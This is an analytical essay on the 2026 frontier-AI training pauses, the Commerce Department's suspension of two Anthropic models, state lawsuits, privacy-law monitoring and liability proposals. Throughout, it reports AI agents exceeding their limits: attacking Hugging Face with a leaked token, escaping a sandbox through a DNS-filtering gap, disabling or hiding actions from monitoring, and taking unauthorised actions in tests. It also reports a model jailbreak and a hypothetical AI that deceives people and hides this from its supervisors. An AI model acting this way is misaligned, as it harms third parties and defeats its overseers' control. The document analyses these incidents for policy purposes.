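The 2026 pauses affected models that the developers had not yet released. Most involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its second began after one of its research models got limited internet access in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

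| Date in 2026 | What the developers did | What officials and others did |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 July | OpenAI stopped the tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack and restricted other research runs | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| Late July or early August | OpenAI began a two-week pause in some training | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for help in building a way to slow development |
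| 3 August | | 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model | |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold | |
| 24 August | | Alabama announced its subpoena |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the largest run | |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks | |
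| 20 September | An OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment | California opened a formal investigation at some point this month |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models again | |
| 30 September | | California served its subpoena; the FTC confirmed its investigation |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed training | |

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

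OpenAI has not published the date it began holding back its largest run, so the length of the hold is uncertain. If it began straight after the attack, it lasted about six weeks. OpenAI also had not said when Astra would come out, so outsiders can't measure how late the release was.

### Why did OpenAI slow down in August?

OpenAI gave two reasons in its August post: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI did not name any regulator.

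OpenAI gave reporters a slightly different account, saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had shown how urgent they were (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That account is hard to reconcile with the restrictions OpenAI imposed immediately after the attack. It fits the slowdown of Astra better, because Astra took no part in the attack and OpenAI's own framework covered such a model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

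By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, using flaws it had found itself. This kind of ability could contribute to a large cyberattack, so the slowdown was relevant to catastrophic risk.

The letter of 3 August from the attorneys general is the only known action by consumer-protection authorities that could have influenced these decisions from the start. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it must have begun by 4 August, at most one day after the date on the letter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the first halt in July, which would rule out the letter as an initial influence.

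OpenAI's actions don't match what the letter asked for either. The attorneys general had asked it to stop testing whether its models could carry out advanced hacking. OpenAI paused training, which they had not asked for, and kept testing Astra's hacking. It also built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, because Astra might have seen the answers to an older one. This suggests that OpenAI was not mainly trying to satisfy the attorneys general.

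The law may have had a less direct influence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A company that ignored its own framework would also risk a deception claim. In August 2026, with 15 attorneys general telling it to preserve its records, OpenAI would have taken a serious legal risk if it had found that Astra might be Critical and carried on as before.

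But OpenAI had written most of the framework in 2023, before any state had acted against the company. Developers can also rewrite their promises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI was already revising the framework in August, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that in February Anthropic had softened its own commitment to pause.

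### Anthropic paused without a letter

The 15 attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI, but Anthropic, which had similar problems, also paused. This is some evidence that the letter was not the main cause of OpenAI's pause. Two incidents involving Anthropic's models became public in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, longer than OpenAI's two-week pause but perhaps not longer than the hold on OpenAI's largest run.

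This comparison is imperfect because the FTC's investigation of both companies began that summer, so Anthropic may have been dealing with the agency in private. Anthropic could also see what was happening to OpenAI. Still, both companies had agents that broke into other people's systems, and both paused, though only OpenAI had received the letter. The incidents therefore explain the pauses better than the letter does.

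Anthropic's public statements were confusing. Axios reported that on 14 August Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But a pause of several weeks between late July and the end of August had probably already begun by then, or was about to. Anthropic may have meant that its rules did not oblige it to stop. Its other safety work predates the incidents, since it began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April.

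### Pressure from staff, rivals and Congress

Employees had more leverage than the attorneys general that summer, because a frontier developer can cope with a subpoena much more easily than with losing the people who train its models. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI was also losing senior people, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

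Competition both encouraged and discouraged pauses. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each wanted to look like the safer of the two, but neither could risk falling far behind. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that a temporary pause by one company would not keep humans in charge. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

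Congress mostly asked for information. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, lawmakers asked OpenAI to release the logs of the attack and answer questions by 24 August. OpenAI published its long account of the attack two days after the deadline. The deadline may have affected when OpenAI published the account, but the company had already promised a technical report on 18 August.

### The six days in September

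OpenAI's second pause is easier to explain. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Condon's report, written the day after the pause began, instead notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Both incidents may have contributed, but the escape is the more likely cause because it involved the training environment.

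California served its subpoena five days after this pause began and one day before it ended, so the subpoena cannot have caused the pause and clearly did not prolong it. Bonta had already announced a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), which Duball dates to September in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The investigation could have made OpenAI more nervous about another escape, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

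The White House opposed a slowdown. In the week of the pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI seems to have made good use of the short pause. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws the company had not known about, which it fixed before it resumed training without internet access. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word for much of this. In a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A regulator with inspection powers could have required such a check before training restarted.

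### When the Commerce Department stopped two models

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market worldwide, which no privacy or consumer agency has done. Anthropic received the order on 12 June and began shutting off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. It confirmed the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

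The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It decided that it could comply only by blocking access for everyone.

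The government never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. The Commerce Department had often used such letters for chips bound for China, but it had never before applied one to all foreigners everywhere.

Fable is a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Officials were worried because someone had found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It also warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. That is probably right, because no developer has a model that resists every jailbreak.

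The order lasted 18 days. Commerce first let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised, perhaps in return, to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Early access would constrain development if Anthropic had to wait for the test results. It was not entirely new, since the US government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

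The order clearly caused this suspension. Anthropic disabled the models within hours of receiving it, said that it disagreed, and restored them once the order ended. The motive for the order is less clear. Anthropic had been quarrelling with the administration over military uses of its models, and some critics saw the order as punishment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, although barring foreign employees from the company's best ones could have slowed its research if the order had lasted.

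The suspension is another reason for caution in attributing the August pauses to consumer-protection enforcement. By then both companies had seen the federal government remove a leading product in one evening, without a hearing or a public explanation. They also faced a voluntary federal review of new models, and the government had not released its details. If fear of government action did influence the pauses, the companies had more reason to fear the Commerce Department than a consumer-protection suit.

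### Small fines and expensive stops

Italy's €15 million fine, since annulled, is the only one that European privacy regulators have imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. It equaled about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The Garante imposed it in 2024, when OpenAI's revenue reportedly reached about $3.7 billion. The fine, worth roughly $16 million, was about 0.4% of that revenue, or a day and a half's worth.

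Fortune reported in October 2026 that two of the largest developers, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta, planned capital spending for the year of up to $205 billion and $145 billion respectively. At that rate Alphabet spends $16 million in about 40 minutes. A fine on Alphabet could be larger, because the GDPR's maximum rises with revenue. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so the 4% ceiling would be around $16 billion, slightly less than a month of its capital spending. No regulator has imposed a fine close to that size in a case about AI training.

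An order to stop can cost far more than a fine. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has an annual turnover of €10 billion and earns a quarter of it in the EU. A European ban would cost it about €48 million in revenue each week. After four weeks it would have lost €192 million, almost 13 times the Italian fine. In the ninth week its losses would pass €400 million, the largest upper-tier fine it could face. Some customers would also move to a competitor and might not come back.

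Orders that change how a developer works can be expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing power it monitors. If Tarn ran $500 million worth of such work a year, a court order requiring the same monitoring would cost it about $100 million a year. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which is close to the size of the Italian fine.

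A regulator that can impose only a modest fine may still influence a developer if it can also ban training. In 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train on Europeans' posts without being fined, probably because the DPC could have banned the training. Investors also care about the risk. Bove pointed out that the possibility of another shutdown created uncertainty for Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

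The threat of enforcement is less credible, however, for research models than for products. A European authority can ban a chatbot by its own order, which cuts off income immediately. To stop a training run in California, Bonta has to persuade a judge, and OpenAI may have finished the run by the time a court hears the case.

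## Can this enforcement make AI less safe?

Even if enforcement does little to improve safety, it could still reduce it in three ways. A developer that fears lawsuits may say less about the dangers it finds. Privacy rules may keep it from spotting a user who is planning an attack. Pressure over harm to teenagers may divert staff from work on catastrophic risk. There is some evidence that legal pressure makes developers more guarded. The evidence that privacy law hinders monitoring is weaker, and the concern about staff rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

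### How California uses OpenAI's own words

Frontier developers publish system cards, safety frameworks and incident reports that other companies would keep private. The lawyers who sue them read these documents, and the California Attorney General's Office based much of its complaint on what OpenAI and its staff had disclosed.

| What OpenAI or its staff disclosed | What California uses it to argue |
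|---|---|
| OpenAI tests its models in secure sandboxes and monitors them robustly | OpenAI misled its customers and the public |
| AI-powered cyberattacks are a serious risk (a warning OpenAI has given for nearly a decade) | OpenAI could foresee the attack |
| OpenAI runs some experiments without the safeguards in its public models | OpenAI took the risk deliberately |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | The July attack was part of a pattern |
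| There is a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon | The danger is real and urgent |

Only the statement about sandboxes and monitoring is a promise. The others are warnings and admissions, which outsiders need in order to prepare for a danger.

Public statements are also easy to prove. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements, but makes all other allegations on "information and belief". The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August relied on "facts already in the public record", as City & State PA (2026) reports. If OpenAI had said less publicly, the attorneys general would have had to investigate before making most of their accusations.

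### Has OpenAI become less candid?

OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face attack in August despite the threat of lawsuits. The attorneys general had told it to preserve its records three weeks earlier, and Alabama had announced its subpoena two days earlier. The account includes details that could hurt OpenAI in court. One agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked login token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI also disclosed that, before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Safety researchers can learn from these figures that an agent may become dangerous when it has an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up, but a plaintiff can also use them to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen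 the attack.

OpenAI's first announcement, in July, seemed so unguarded that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins took it mainly for publicity, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But OpenAI also had good reasons to talk. Within days of its admission, AI executives were demanding more detail (Fortune, 2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive was calling for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

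According to California, OpenAI was much less open with the state's investigators, and the public still doesn't know what happened in most of the 80-odd incidents. This is the best evidence that legal pressure reduces candour, though it comes from the side that is suing. OpenAI's spokesperson says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In early October, after the subpoena arrived, OpenAI still reported that its agents had been able to disable monitoring.

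OpenAI seems to have been more reluctant to disclose its documents than its conclusions. This still hurts safety, because outsiders need the documents to check the conclusions.

### Would a developer do better to promise less?

Because deception law holds a developer only to what it has promised, lawyers at Tarn, the invented developer, might replace its promise to monitor every test with a vaguer one: "We monitor tests where we judge it appropriate." Outsiders would then have no firm promise to hold Tarn to, and employees who wanted to delay a risky test could no longer cite the company's own rules. OpenAI slowed work on Astra largely because of its framework, so vaguer frameworks would be a real loss for safety.

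Developers show signs of loosening their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic softened its commitment to pause, a month after California's SB 53 made published frameworks binding. Also in February, according to Fortune (2026), a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it launched GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputes this. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had promised something specific, and other developers will have noticed. Still, competition explains the loosening at least as well as fear of lawsuits does, because rivals may overtake a company that keeps a promise to pause.

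Vague promises would not protect Tarn from claims of unfairness or public nuisance. In those cases, a state could still use Tarn's warnings to show that the company knew the risk. To avoid that, Tarn would also have to stop publishing warnings and incident reports, which is harder to get away with.

SB 53 and other laws now make some disclosure compulsory, and when a rule binds every developer, none is put at a disadvantage by being honest. This protection may weaken, because xAI is challenging another California law, AB 2013, on free speech grounds. That law requires developers to publish information about their training data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have complied without suing, but that xAI's arguments could work against future transparency rules. The case had reached a federal appeals court by July 2026, according to the Open Markets Institute (2026).

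Employees also talk about problems inside their companies. Some of the most damaging allegations against OpenAI, such as the claim that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, concern internal disputes that no system card would have mentioned. Hiding a problem from investigators can also be a crime. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach. An executive deciding whether to disclose an escaped agent has to weigh a possible fine for the company against the risk of being convicted personally.

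A developer's best course is probably to promise only what it already does and to keep reporting what goes wrong. A false promise of monitoring is worse than no promise, so lawsuits make AI somewhat safer if they push companies to do this.

Legislators could also reduce the legal risk companies take when they are honest about their failures. California already stops plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs as proof that it was negligent, so OpenAI can tighten its sandboxes without admitting fault. But that rule usually doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repairs. US aviation law goes further by barring plaintiffs who sue for damages after a plane crash from using the federal safety board's accident report as evidence, though they can still prove the same facts by other means. A similar rule for reports on AI incidents would let companies explain their failures more freely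 without shielding them from liability.

### Privacy law and the search for misuse

Developers use software to search conversations for signs that someone wants help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a shooting, and staff read some of the conversations it flags. The developer may then ban the user, keep a record so that it can recognise the person later, or call the police. The GDPR offers a legal basis for each of these steps, even though it lets a company use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and requires the company to delete the data once that need has passed.

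| What the developer does | Likely legal basis under the GDPR | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scans conversations with software | Legitimate interest in preventing misuse | It must tell users, and a less intrusive method must not work as well |
| Has staff read flagged conversations | Legitimate interest | Only the staff who need access should have it |
| Keeps records of banned users | Legitimate interest | It must delete them when they are no longer needed |
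| Warns the police | Protecting someone's life, legitimate interest, or a legal duty to report | It should pass on only what is relevant |

The GDPR protects health data more strictly than most other personal data, so a legitimate interest is not enough by itself to justify processing conversations about a person's health, including a mental health crisis. A developer can't easily know in advance which threatening conversations will also contain a psychiatric history.

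Real threats are also very rare, which makes it hard to say how much monitoring is necessary. Suppose Tarn has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. Its software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the rest, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be dangerous, and staff would have to read thousands of innocent people's conversations to find the 90. A regulator could reasonably demand better software or tighter control over who reads the flagged conversations.

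For catastrophic risk, deletion is the bigger worry. Someone who wants to make a pathogen might spread the questions over several months, and a developer that deletes everything after 30 days would never see them together. Developers do make exceptions, and as of 2025, Anthropic's policy let it keep conversations for up to two years if its software had flagged them as breaking its rules. This helps with users who have been flagged, but not with someone who spreads out questions that each look harmless.

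So far this conflict is mostly theoretical. None of Italy's nine conditions limited OpenAI's searches for misuse, and Ireland's interventions against Meta and X concerned training data. No European regulator appears to have ordered a frontier developer to stop looking for dangerous users.

In May 2025, by contrast, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new conversations ended in September. The order preserved an enormous number of chats but did little for safety, because stored chats help identify dangerous users only if someone is allowed to search them. OpenAI said it stored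 the chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could open them.

### When should a company call the police?

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Months earlier, OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a family's lawsuit described in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reports that the company closed the account and considered alerting the police but did not. She later opened a second account.

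In April, seven families sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In September, people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints, which accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia sued in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

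Privacy law would probably have allowed OpenAI to call the police. Canadian law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, and US law on electronic communications has a similar exception. But the attack was still months away, so a cautious lawyer might have said there was no emergency yet. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer users to the police if reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer people at risk of harming themselves, and gave their privacy as the reason. Privacy therefore did affect when OpenAI called the police, but through a policy the company had set itself.

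Soon after the shooting, before the end of February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer such an account. The families had not yet sued, so public anger and government pressure explain the change better than the lawsuits do.

British Columbia still has to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn. People generally have no legal duty to prevent a stranger's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, when it held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient has threatened. But a chatbot company is not a therapist, and its reviewers may not know who the target is. Kyla Lee, in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, calls the legal theory new and the obstacles real.

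These suits could discourage monitoring more than privacy law has. OpenAI faces them partly because it scanned its users' conversations. A developer that never did so would have had no warning to ignore or reviewers to overrule. Courts can reduce the incentive to avoid monitoring by also holding companies responsible for failing to monitor, but it is unclear whether they will.

A victory for the province could also make developers report almost anyone who seems threatening. If Tarn reported everyone its software flagged, the police would receive about 10,000 false reports along with the 90 real ones. Some users would respond by running an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can see what they ask. A statute with a clear threshold for reporting would probably work better than leaving each company to guess what a jury will think. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires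 hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

OpenAI has refused to give British Columbia the shooter's conversations, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the threat was. Privacy may be part of the reason, but the conversations are also likely to be the most important evidence in the lawsuits.

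### Does legal pressure pull safety staff away?

Until July 2026, most of the legal pressure on frontier developers concerned privacy and harm to chatbot users. A developer has a limited number of experienced evaluators and limited time before each launch. If its lawyers want a new test for emotional dependence, the developer may have to delay testing whether its model helps users with pathogens.

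Enforcement could plausibly draw staff away from work on dangerous capabilities, but there is little public evidence that it has. In September 2025, California Attorney General Bonta said that OpenAI had put "some of their top people" in a room with his office to discuss children's safety, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Senior people evidently spent some time on the subject, but that doesn't show that anyone stopped working on dangerous capabilities. The following month, OpenAI presented emotional reliance as an addition to its standard safety tests, not a replacement for any of them. OpenAI can also afford to hire child psychologists without dismissing the biologists who work on dangerous capabilities.

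The best-known complaint about neglected safety work at OpenAI is Florida's claim that one team got far less computing power than the company had promised. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024, before any state had sued the company over harm to chatbot users, so those suits cannot have caused the shortfall. A more likely cause is that OpenAI's own products needed the computing power.

By contrast, OpenAI says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment during its training pause in August 2026, and that this work delayed its frontier research. The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability prompted the move. But California and the FTC have since been asking about escaped agents too, so some of the legal pressure now encourages work that people worried about catastrophic risk would want done.

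To measure any diversion, a researcher would need to know how a developer divided its safety staff, computing power and spending before and after a lawsuit. Developers do not appear to publish those figures. Comparing system cards from before and after the lawsuit would be a rough substitute, since they would show a drop in tests for weapons or loss of control. The FTC, which has already demanded safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic, could ask developers for the figures.

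## Is law built for present harms a workable tool against catastrophic risk?

People who follow AI policy disagree about how much to expect from privacy and consumer-protection cases. Some think the existing laws work and officials should use them more. Others want new rules that could stop a dangerous model before it does damage. Officials in the Trump administration tend to see state action on AI as a burden on innovation. A fourth group would rather focus on making society more resilient to harm.

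### Using the laws that already exist

When Florida sued OpenAI, EPIC wrote that "no law has an AI exemption" and urged other states to use their existing powers. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, similarly wrote in a 2023 article that AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules", as quoted in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told CyberScoop that improving a product does not justify violating people's privacy to collect data.

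A more ambitious claim is that enforcing these laws also prepares officials and companies for larger dangers. Ben Winters, then a lawyer at EPIC, argued that the threat of model deletion makes companies keep track of which data went into which model, because a company that can't tell may have to delete more. Keeping track could also help against catastrophic risk, since a developer that knows where its training data came from can more easily find and remove papers on making viruses more contagious. But there is no public sign that a deletion order has led a frontier developer to do this.

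*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans et al., 2025) argues that even voluntary safety standards already have some legal force through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. American courts can find a company's precautions unreasonable even if they were common in its industry. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still blamed the owners. A judge could similarly find that OpenAI was careless to leave its hacking tests unmonitored, even if its competitors did the same.

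### Rules that apply before harm

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, is worth $50 billion and its model causes $1 trillion of damage. Tarn's owners lose their whole investment, but that covers only 5% of the damage. A $1 trillion disaster costs them no more than a $50 billion one, so they have no financial reason to spend more to prevent the larger one.

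The prospect of bankruptcy can even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a company that has caused more harm than it can pay for but has not yet lost in court. It might "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would go bankrupt otherwise.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has become less confident in lawsuits as a way to govern AI. In 2024 he wrote in a newspaper that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treated tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that liability alone was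 inadequate, partly because it discourages developers from investigating risks. He now wants officials or independent experts empowered to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks before anyone is hurt.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved in the same direction. His company supported state laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in detail.

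- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
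- A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

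His June proposal gave the government power over model deployment. After that, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release attacked Hugging Face, and a rule limited to releases might not have covered it. The November version of his proposal also covers training and internal use.

Older laws sometimes let regulators act before harm occurs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission stopped several companies before they began training on private messages, though only to protect personal data. Officials have acted on dangerous behaviour by AI agents only after an incident. California, for example, sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack.

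The power to block models also has risks. In June 2026, a secret Commerce Department order cut off all customers' access to two Anthropic models over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. In his November proposal, Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", seemingly in response to that order.

Yet Anthropic seems willing to give the same department a lot of power. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft of the company's proposed bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is close to California's definition of catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*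 reports that Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. If its leaders did not want to act, nobody else could, whereas under consumer law a state can sue when the FTC does nothing.

### Making developers pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that a company can't pay for a catastrophe but thinks liability can still prevent one. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been far worse, courts make the developer pay the victims punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter, on top of compensation. The punitive damages would equal the expected cost of the larger disaster.

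In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives another $20 million. A company that expects to pay such damages has a reason to avoid the risk.

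Current law would rarely allow this award. Plaintiffs can usually get punitive damages only if the defendant was malicious or reckless, which Weil admits would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards beyond a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts could relax the recklessness rule, but his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024) concludes that legislation is the more likely route. He was still arguing for changes to the law in October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

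The calculation also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the jury put it at one in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $10 million. At one in 10 million, they would be $100,000. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that any regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, when it decides how strict to be. A jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed, so it has more evidence.

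Weil also wants to replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for any injury the animal causes. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that American tort law already offers this framework for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes more account of the benefits that risky work brings to other people. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI.

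Strict liability gives frontier AI developers a reason to look for new precautions, because they must pay for harm even if they were not negligent. Negligence law mostly pushes companies to adopt known precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. Weil would also require developers to buy insurance that costs more as their models become more dangerous. Developers would then have to convince an insurer to cover them before training or releasing a model, so liability would start to work like a rule that applies before harm occurs.

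The Hugging Face attack is close to what Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but revealed a failure that might have done much more. But punitive damages require someone to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he would not. California has sued, but the cap on the penalties it can seek does not rise with the size of the disaster risked, so it could win and OpenAI could still pay far less than the expected cost of a catastrophe.

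### How the new state laws compare

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei regards all three as transparency laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | GDPR | California's Unfair Competition Law | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
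|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Processing personal data | Any unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Training a very large model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
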